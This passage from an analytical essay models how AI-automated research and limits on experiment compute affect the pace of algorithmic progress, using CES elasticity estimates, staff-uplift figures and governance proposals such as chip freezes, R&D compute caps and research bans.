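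Cotra then raises the figure to about ten, because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Suppose algorithms normally improve threefold a year, returns to research are one, and researchers don't duplicate each other's work. Doubling the pace at first takes twice the usual research effort, and so four times the labor. After six months at the doubled pace, algorithms are 1.7 times as efficient as they would otherwise have been, and the next percentage gain takes 1.7 times as much work. Keeping up the doubled pace then takes 3.5 times the usual effort and 12 times the usual labor. After a full year, it takes 36 times the usual labor.

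Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain but notes that it agrees surprisingly well with the uplift of about twelve that Anthropic's staff report from internal models. The agreement is less impressive because the staff's figure is not a measurement.

Greenblatt and Cotra both assume a Cobb-Douglas function, in which σ is exactly one. Their answers depend on this assumption, and neither calculation tests whether labor can replace experiments. The table shows results for other values of σ, using Greenblatt's other numbers, with experiment compute held at its usual level and no allowance for easy ideas running out.

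| σ | Uplift needed to double overall progress | Overall pace with an uplift of 2.5 | Overall pace with an uplift of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Impossible | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 0.7 | 8 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 5.3 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 4.2 | 1.5 | 4.0 |

σ hardly matters if the uplift is small, and no value in the table then produces a doubled pace. It matters much more if the uplift is twelve, in which case a doubled pace would imply a σ of about 0.6, making labor and experiments fairly strong complements. But if we allow for ideas getting harder to find, as Cotra does, the same uplift and pace fit a σ of one. METR would not have been surprised by a pace anywhere from 1.3 to 3, a range that covers three of the four rows in the last column.

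### How much faster researchers really work

An independent measurement of uplift would therefore be useful. The figure of twelve comes from informal emoji polls of employees on the company's Slack, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. METR (2026) had already found, in a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, that a more formal survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. People are also bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. In a METR trial in early 2025, software developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

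Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that employees contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, and warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a July 2026 analysis, Thomas Kwa of METR tried to estimate the size of that overstatement. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the analysis.

If researchers used to spend half their time on code and AI doesn't help with their other work, then with a Cobb-Douglas function for the two kinds of work, eight times the code multiplies a researcher's output by 8^0.5, or about 2.8. The result hardly changes if code and other work are complements or substitutes. If they are complements, researchers now spend less time coding and more on everything else, so each hour of coding must produce more than eight times as much code as before. If they are substitutes, researchers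 now code nearly all day, and the productivity of each hour has risen less. These differences roughly cancel, so the uplift stays between 2.75 and 2.91 for elasticities of substitution between 0.5 and 2.

This elasticity is between coding and other research work, so it can't stand in for σ. But the eightfold increase in code rules out very low values of the elasticity between coding and other work. If the two had to grow in fixed proportion, even infinitely fast coding could at most have doubled the amount of code.

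Kwa then lowers the estimate for three reasons. First, AI probably speeds up unimportant code more than important code, which reduces the uplift to between 2.3 and 2.7. Second, AI tends to write longer programs for the same job. In METR's early trial, ten developers wrote about 1.8 times as much code when they could use AI, although the data are consistent with anything from 1.2 to 2.6. Adjusting for that brings the uplift down to about two. Third, researchers now write programs they wouldn't have bothered with before, such as a web page for viewing one project's results, and they write some of them for fun. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5 from coding alone, and help with reading, planning or analysis would add to that.

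Kwa's figure of 2.5 is for the spring and the staff polls' figure of 12 is for October, after at least one stronger model had arrived, so they don't strictly conflict. But such a large jump in a few months would be extraordinary, and at least part of the gap probably comes from how people answer polls. Caution about the twelvefold figure matters because it is about what the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues required for self-sustaining progress.

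Kwa also calculates that, under Greenblatt's formula, tripling compute every year would multiply research effort by 1.6 each year without any help from AI. If compute grew eightfold over two years while uplift reached 3.5, research effort would rise 5.1-fold, and more than half of that growth would come from the added compute.

### Tadepalli's objection: somebody ran the extra experiments

Greenblatt and Cotra ask what AI would do if experiment compute stayed at its usual level. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic would not have kept it at that level. More productive researchers make each chip they use more valuable, so the company has a strong reason to give them more chips.

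Under Greenblatt's formula, if AI makes labor K times as productive and the price of compute stays the same, a company does best by also increasing its experiment compute K times. Research then speeds up by a factor of K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K. On a log scale, AI contributes 55% of this gain and the extra compute 45%. According to Barlark, if this split is applied to the 80% that METR credits to AI, 44% is due to AI and 36% to compute, with the remaining 20% due to other causes.

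It also changes how much uplift the doubled pace implies. With experiment compute unchanged, Greenblatt's numbers imply an uplift of 5.3. If compute rose in step with labor, an uplift of 2.5 would be enough, which is Kwa's central estimate, and the tenfold figure would be much too high.

METR's report doesn't exclude this. It rules out faster growth in training compute, but Tadepalli points out that experiment compute is separate. The interviews suggest that researchers did run more experiments. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now try far more of them. Another described being "only bottlenecked on ideas & compute", no longer on code.

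These remarks are some of the most direct published evidence on whether labor can substitute for compute. At Anthropic, more labor seems to have led to more tests, which is what we would expect if labor and compute are complements. But Anthropic keeps buying chips, so its researchers have little reason to conserve them, and they might work differently if chips ran short.

AI would deserve more of the credit if compute became more expensive as Anthropic used more of it. This may happen because extra chips have to come from suppliers with long waiting lists or be taken from training and customers. Barlark summarizes calculations in which AI's share reaches 80% only if the cost of an additional unit of compute rises about 2.5-fold each time the company doubles its use. Anthropic may also have been slow to move its chips. In that case, AI's share would reach 80% if the company had made less than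 a third of the best adjustment after a full year, which Tadepalli finds hard to believe. METR's figure is harder to defend if labor and compute are complements, because extra labor then raises the value of chips even more.

Greenblatt's formula reproduces both conditions, but it gives AI's share of only the acceleration that came from AI and compute together. If a fifth of the total acceleration had other causes, AI would account for 64% of the total, not 80%. For AI to account for 80% in that case, experiment compute could not have risen above its usual path at all. A larger weight on labor would also support METR's figure, but Ho and Whitfill derived a smaller weight, one third, from OpenAI's spending, which reduces AI's share to about 27%.

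The objection's weakest assumption is that Anthropic could expand its experiments so much. Only growth beyond the usual trend matters, and the company's total spending on compute was already rising fourfold a year. If R&D already used 60% of the chips, as seems possible from OpenAI's 2024 figures, moving every remaining chip into research would increase R&D compute by only two thirds. A 2.5-fold increase would have required buying chips much faster than before or shrinking the share that goes to training runs, and nobody outside the company knows whether it did either.

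Tadepalli's charitable reading of METR's 80% is that the evaluators may also have credited AI with the extra experiments, because nobody would have wanted to run them without AI. That is a reasonable way to explain what caused the acceleration, but it gives the wrong number for predicting what would happen if the supply of new chips stopped. If AI and compute together doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, and each grew by the same factor, AI help without the extra compute would have made progress only about 1.5 times as fast.

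The distinction also matters for Anthropic's safety policy. Cotra explains that the policy's threshold is met when progress reaches twice its earlier pace, provided that the acceleration plausibly came from AI and not from growth in compute or other inputs. She thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the company's models had crossed its early warning threshold by mid-July. Someone who accepts Tadepalli's split could reasonably disagree.

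### What the companies report about their compute

Figures on how much compute AI companies use for experiments would settle much of this question. Anthropic took a step toward publishing such figures in September 2026 with *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people oversee that work, and how the company allocates its compute.

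Between July 13 and 20, AI-driven research used about 12% of Anthropic's R&D compute, and safety work about 6%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. One week of data can't show a trend. If most of the 12% went into running the AI researchers, this took few chips away from experiments. By Greenblatt's formula, giving up 12% of experiment compute reduces research effort by about 6%, and even a modest uplift from the AI researchers would make up for that many times over. But in that case Anthropic could increase this use of chips at most eightfold before it had none left for experiments.

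The share of work that AI leads has grown much faster than that. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same release, says that Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude did none of the measured work entirely on its own. For these figures, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from internal records and had Claude investigate how people and AI had carried them out, and a separate copy of Claude graded the results. The percentages count tasks, and a task that AI leads may hardly limit progress. For example, testing an optimizer involves dozens of tasks, and most of them are easier than deciding whether to believe the result.

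OpenAI disclosed that the share of its research compute used for coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Since a share can't exceed 100%, it must have started at 1% or less. The increase shows how quickly a company can expand its AI workforce when that workforce uses few of its chips, but it is little evidence of how quickly the workforce could grow after that, when each further doubling would take a noticeable number of chips from experiments.

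Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose that companies also report what share of their R&D spending goes to capital such as chips. That share alone wouldn't show whether thinking can replace experiments. AI systems that do research run on chips, so replacing people with them raises the capital share either way. A useful report would separate the compute that runs these systems from the compute that runs their experiments.

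### Why growing compute hides the bottleneck

In a CES function, if labor and compute grow by the same factor, research effort also grows by that factor, whatever the elasticity of substitution σ is. A company therefore can't observe whether labor and compute are complements unless one grows faster than the other.

At Anthropic, research labor has probably grown faster than compute, but not by very much. If its staff doubled or tripled in a year, as at other leading companies, and AI made them 2.5 to 12 times as productive, research labor grew 5- to 36-fold. That is probably an overestimate, because AI was already helping at the start of the year. Spending on compute grew about fourfold, so labor per chip rose ninefold at most and may have barely changed. Fully automating research while compute stayed fixed could raise it by a factor of thousands.

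The doubled pace is therefore consistent with very different explanations. Labor and experiments could be substitutes with an uplift of about four, or complements with an uplift of twelve. Or the uplift could be 2.5 with experiments growing in proportion, in which case the data can't be used to estimate σ. Anthropic's pace today would be the same in all three cases, but it would soon differ between them if the company stopped buying chips.

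Longer observation could narrow them down even without a freeze. In the earlier example with returns of one, sustaining a doubled pace takes six times the usual research effort after one year and 18 times after two. If σ is 0.7 and compute has a weight of 0.45, adding labor can raise effort at most about 6.4-fold while experiment compute stays on its usual path. The doubled pace then couldn't last two years, so observing it for that long would suggest a σ of at least about 0.78. With returns of two, however, the effort needed after two years is only six times the usual level, and a σ of 0.7 would remain possible.

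This test works only if outsiders know how much experiment compute the company used, because doubling that compute also doubles the ceiling. METR has seen data on training compute, staff numbers and AI use at Anthropic. A yearly figure for experiment compute, even one that showed only growth, would let other researchers separate the effect of more thinking from the effect of more experiments.

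## A worked case: computing power frozen, AI researchers multiplied

Suppose a leading AI company stops adding chips on the same day that AI systems multiply its effective research labor by thirty. Effective labor already accounts for duplicated work and for differences in quality between AI and human researchers. Compute has a weight of 0.45, as in Redwood Research's formula. Greenblatt offered that formula for increases of less than about thirtyfold, so this example is at the edge of the range where it might hold.

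### The immediate change

With compute at 1 and labor at 30, the CES function gives very different results depending on σ.

| σ | Calculation | Research effort (before = 1) | Evidence for this σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The scarcer input sets the limit | 1 | Whitfill and Wu's estimate of −0.10, for near-frontier experiments only |
| 0.5 | 1 ÷ (0.45 + 0.55/30) | 2.1 | None |
| 0.67 | 1 ÷ (0.45 + 0.55/√30)² | 3.3 | Close to the 0.7 estimated for manufacturing |
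| 0.83 | 1 ÷ (0.45 + 0.55/30^0.2)^5 | 4.9 | Davidson's judgment, as the low end of a likely range |
| 1 | 30^0.55 | 6.5 | None, though several models assume it |
| 2.58 | (0.45 + 0.55 × 30^0.61)^1.63 | 13 | Whitfill and Wu's estimate for raw compute |

These are illustrations, not forecasts. Only the top and bottom rows are based on estimates from AI companies, and both estimates come from the same unreliable data.

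A freeze also stops training runs from growing, and Greenblatt estimates that this growth accounts for a third of AI progress. Research effort therefore has to rise by half to keep overall progress at its old pace. Overall progress slows by a third at σ = 0, but is about 1.4 times as fast as before at σ = 0.5 and 4.3 times as fast at σ = 1.

### When the pace keeps rising

After the first day, labor grows at the same rate as algorithmic efficiency. If σ is one, the pace of progress keeps rising only if returns to research, r, exceed one divided by the weight on labor. This break-even value varies a lot across Greenblatt's range of plausible labor weights.

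The last column of the next table shows how fast algorithms must have been improving for r to be that high, assuming that past research effort grew as in Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI.

| Weight on labor | Break-even r | Past improvement in algorithms that this implies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.43 | 4-fold a year |
| 0.55 | 1.82 | 7-fold a year |
| 0.3 | 3.33 | 49-fold a year |

At the threefold pace that Ho and Whitfill used, progress slows after the initial jump in all three rows. At tenfold, Ho's later best guess, it accelerates in the first two. So even someone certain that σ is one would need a better measurement of past progress to tell whether a freeze would prevent an explosion.

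If σ is below one, the pace of progress eventually falls unless past discoveries make the next percentage gain easier (φ > 1). It often starts falling right after the jump, because labor is already so abundant that more of it adds little. At σ = 0.83, the pace rises after the jump only if r is above 2.6. If r is 3, it rises until algorithms are about three times as efficient, then declines. At σ = 0.5, r would have to be above 25 for the pace to rise at all.

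### How much a company could still gain

Algorithmic progress can still be fast while it is slowing. The next table assumes that algorithms were improving threefold a year before the freeze. Its last two columns show how much more efficient algorithms become before progress slows to that rate again.

| σ | Gain after one year (r = 1) | Gain after three years (r = 1) | Gain until the old pace returns (r = 1) | Gain until the old pace returns (r = 2) |
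|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.1 | 4.3 | None | None |
| 0.5 | 3.4 | 8.2 | 2.2 | 4.9 |
| 0.67 | 5.2 | 15 | 4.0 | 20 |
| 0.83 | 9.9 | 38 | 11 | 600 |
| 1 | 24 | 190 | 64 | No limit |

If the company had never automated its research but had kept adding staff and chips as before, its algorithms would have become 3 times as efficient after one year and 27 times after three. With thirty times the labor and no new chips, the company falls behind that path after about 15 months if σ = 0.5, about two years if σ = 0.67, and about six years if σ = 1. So with returns of one, the company eventually loses more progress from the freeze than it gains from thirty times the labor, though at σ = 1 it would be far ahead for years.

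The table leaves out σ = 2.58 because the results are implausible. Even with r at 1, algorithms would improve more than 300,000-fold in the first year. Within about three years they would improve by sixteen orders of magnitude, the top of Davidson and Houlden's range for how much improvement is possible. Something the formula leaves out, such as the time training takes, would prevent progress this fast.

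### Shared chips, cheaper experiments and bigger models

The calculation so far leaves out the chips needed to run the extra researchers. If they take half of the chips that used to run experiments, research effort at σ = 1 is 4.8 times its old level instead of 6.5. At σ = 0.5 it is only 1.1 times its old level, and at σ = 0 it falls by half. A company that knew σ was low would do better to run fewer AI researchers. At σ = 0.5, effort is highest when they get an eighth of the chips, which multiplies labor by 7.5 and effort by 1.7.

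This competition for chips always reduces the gain, but matters less as algorithms improve and each AI researcher needs fewer chips. It also seems to have been mild so far, since Anthropic reported that AI-driven research used 12% of R&D compute. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its research organization was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August, and the median researcher used more than $600 worth of inference a day at list prices. OpenAI expects that compute may limit progress more as other bottlenecks shrink.

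That could happen quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* report that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents has been doubling roughly every month. If the agents' running time grew as fast, it would reach thirty agent-workdays per human workday a little over three months after mid-August, although an agent's workday may be worth much less than a person's. New hardware has helped to increase the capacity to run these agents, and a freeze would end that source of growth. Over a year, the world's capacity to run agents grew faster than its computing capacity (4.6-fold compared with 2.6-fold), largely because newer chips are better at this work.

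Reducing the computing power that experiments need has the opposite effect. If better algorithms reduce it as fast as they reduce the computing power needed to run AI researchers, neither input runs short. With r at 1 and σ at 0.5, the pace then stays at 2.1 times the old pace indefinitely. After three years, algorithms are about 1,100 times as efficient, instead of 8 times. This doesn't apply to near-frontier experiments.

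Scale dependence reduces the gain again, because a freeze rules out the larger training runs that some methods need. Suppose such methods account for half of the past doublings in efficiency. Then the old pace and r are both half what they seemed, and at σ = 1 the first-year gain drops from 24-fold to 3.5-fold. Gundlach and colleagues found a much larger share, so half is not an extreme assumption. However, the loss could be smaller for a company that already trains very large models.

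Scale dependence and experiments that need less computing power can each change the result by more than moving σ from 0.5 to 0.83 does, so σ alone isn't enough to forecast progress when computing power is frozen.

### A freeze would have to be imposed

Nothing suggests that computing power will stop growing on its own soon. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the capacity of the AI chips added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. That is down from roughly sixfold in 2023, but the apparent further slowdown since 2024 isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations.

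Support for at least being able to slow AI down has grown inside the industry. Senior executives were among the signatories of the July statement on pacing AI research (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

The table shows research effort under several possible government policies that limit different inputs, at a company whose AI systems can already multiply its labor by thirty. In the third row, R&D compute falls from 60% of the company's chips to 5%, and the limit covers the compute used to run the AI researchers as well as their experiments.

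| Policy | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2.58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit, after compute has grown 2.5-fold | 5.0 | 9.8 | 15 |
| No new chips | 2.1 | 6.5 | 13 |
| R&D compute cut to a twelfth | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| No new chips, and no AI systems in research | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| No new chips, and research labor cut to a tenth of its level before AI | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

### Stopping the growth of chips

A freeze on chips slows research much more if σ is low. At σ = 0.5, it removes more than half of the research effort that the company would otherwise have a year later, compared with about a tenth at σ = 2.58. AI would keep getting more capable in either case, because better algorithms let the same chips train better models every year. To hold capability constant, a government would have to keep lowering the compute it allows in a training run.

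*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty led by the United States and China. The treaty bans training runs above 10^24 calculations, requires approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22, and leaves smaller ones alone. Once algorithms are 100 times as efficient, anyone could train the equivalent of a banned model without being monitored. At the old pace of threefold a year, that takes about four years. The treaty would have to lower its thresholds to prevent this, and how fast it would have to do so depends heavily on σ.

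Suppose instead that governments froze computing power but didn't restrict research, and that AI systems multiplied research labor by thirty. With returns of one, the hundredfold gain would take about two years if σ is 1, six if it is 0.83, twenty if it is 0.67 and forty if it is 0.5. But if the computing power needed for experiments fell as fast as algorithms improved, the gain would take two years even if σ is 0.5. A government that couldn't rule this out would have to plan for the gain to arrive in two years.

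Scher and colleagues want the treaty to take effect before AI systems can automate research, partly because more efficient algorithms could make up for limits on hardware. AI 2040, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, recommends a much later pause. According to Rodriguez and Cox, its plan pauses in the mid-2030s, when AI outperforms top human experts, and uses tradable compute permits to limit growth to one doubling a year. By then AI research labor would be as abundant as in the worked case, so the plan can't rely on limiting chips alone. It also requires companies to publish their AI research, which gives them less reason to invest in new algorithms. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan explains in detail how to make compute visible to governments but includes no procedures for deciding what to do with it.

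A blunter version, a moratorium on data centers, would affect customers as much as researchers. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* (2026) opposes it for that reason and because it would hold back specialized systems, such as AlphaFold, that carry little risk.

### Capping research compute

AI researchers run on chips, so a cap on R&D compute that includes the chips they run on reduces labor and experiments together. Cutting both inputs to a twelfth cuts research effort to a twelfth, whatever the elasticity of substitution (σ) is. This is the main advantage of such a cap over a freeze on chips, and people don't need to agree about σ to accept it. If a cap covered only experiments, the company could move chips to its AI researchers, which would help it a great deal if σ were high.

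A cap on final training runs alone is weaker still, because it leaves out most R&D compute. Epoch AI points out that discussions of compute thresholds are often only about these runs. The essay Keep the Future Human proposes a limit of 10^27 calculations for training but doesn't count discarded trial models, so the limit would leave most experiments unrestricted. A limit on training runs could still slow algorithmic progress if new methods show their value only in large models.

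*How should you slow down AI progress* proposes an annual cap on each company's R&D compute, a tax that rises as the company approaches the cap, and a separate limit on training runs in case companies evade the rest. Companies with approved safety plans could use more. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) gets a similar result by reserving compute for other uses. Companies would have to spend at least 70% of it on serving outside customers and 25% on safety research that they publish. The remaining 5% is the basis for the twelvefold cut in the table. The proposal assumes that the safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would, so the effective cut would be closer to sixfold.

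The most common objection is that companies could evade the restrictions. A company could label research as customer service, split itself into several firms, or pay an outside firm to generate training data with its own models. AI Futures Project would therefore forbid companies to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' data, and would place auditors inside them. Subtracting customer use from a company's total compute would give a rough check on its research use, but the check would fail if the company misreported customer use.

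Partial limits are easy to avoid even without cheating. When OpenAI restricted work with its Astra model in August 2026, the number of chips assigned to Astra-class models in the affected research fell by 59% in a week. About 85% of the freed compute went to other models. If a cap covers only the newest models, much of the research will probably continue on older ones.

While a cap is in place, chip factories and outside researchers keep improving what they make, so companies could reach greater capability by breaking the rules, and more companies could do so. If the government then lifts the cap, progress may jump. A cap that binds only the leaders also lets followers catch up, which matters most for competition with China. AI Futures Project estimates that if the United States halted development altogether, China would need about a year to catch up.

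A constant cap may also slow progress at the wrong time. Most of the extra time comes while AI is still relatively weak, but AI Futures Project would rather have it later, when mistakes are more dangerous and AI systems can help with safety research. In the worked case, this problem is worst at high σ. If r is above one there, efficiency gains keep multiplying the AI researchers that fit under the cap, and progress accelerates again from its lower starting point, so the government would have to keep tightening the cap.

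### Restricting the research itself

Another proposal from AI Futures Project would limit which AI systems may do research, for example to models that finished training at least nine months earlier. Unlike a chip freeze, this has a larger effect when σ is higher. Taking AI systems out of research entirely lowers effort from 13 to 1 if σ is 2.58, but only from 2.1 to 1 if it is 0.5. The policy therefore sacrifices little progress if experiments are a severe bottleneck, and AI Futures Project hopes this might make it acceptable to people who doubt an explosion. The two policies also work well together, since each is strongest where the other is weakest. But auditors would have to decide which uses of a model count as AI research, which is hard when the same model also helps employees with ordinary programming.

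The draft treaty goes further and bans research that advances general AI capabilities, whoever does it. Scher and colleagues concede that such bans are normally a bad idea, but they argue that without one, the smallest chip cluster that inspectors must watch would shrink by two-thirds every year, until ordinary consumer computers became dangerous. A single discovery could also save years of work without warning.

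The treaty has to rely heavily on the ban, because its chip limits leave plenty of room for experiments. It allows up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities, and about half of the innovations that Barnett studied needed no more than eight. For the same reason, he doubts that US export controls slow algorithmic progress in rival countries. His figures cover only published successes, so a small group working in secret would probably find less than they suggest. It would also find it harder to tell which ideas work in big models.

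*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check that countries obey a research ban, from whistleblowers and search warrants to AI systems that review companies' code. The task is easier because perhaps only tens of thousands of people can advance the frontier today. Scher speculatively estimates that a ban would reduce research effort to 1–10% of its earlier level. The main objection is that governments could use the same tools to surveil people, repress political opponents or block legitimate research. Scher and colleagues reply that an unrestricted race would concentrate power even more. That is a reason to accept the risk, but it does not reduce it.

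Automation would make a ban much harder to enforce. As long as people do the research, a secret project needs both rare experts and chips. Once AI systems can do the research, Scher notes, the project needs only chips, and a hidden data center can run both the AI researchers and their experiments. With a hundredth of a leading company's chips and a copy of its best model, such a project would have about a hundredth of the company's research effort, whatever σ is. If every large company had stopped, the project could still be doing the fastest AI research in the world.
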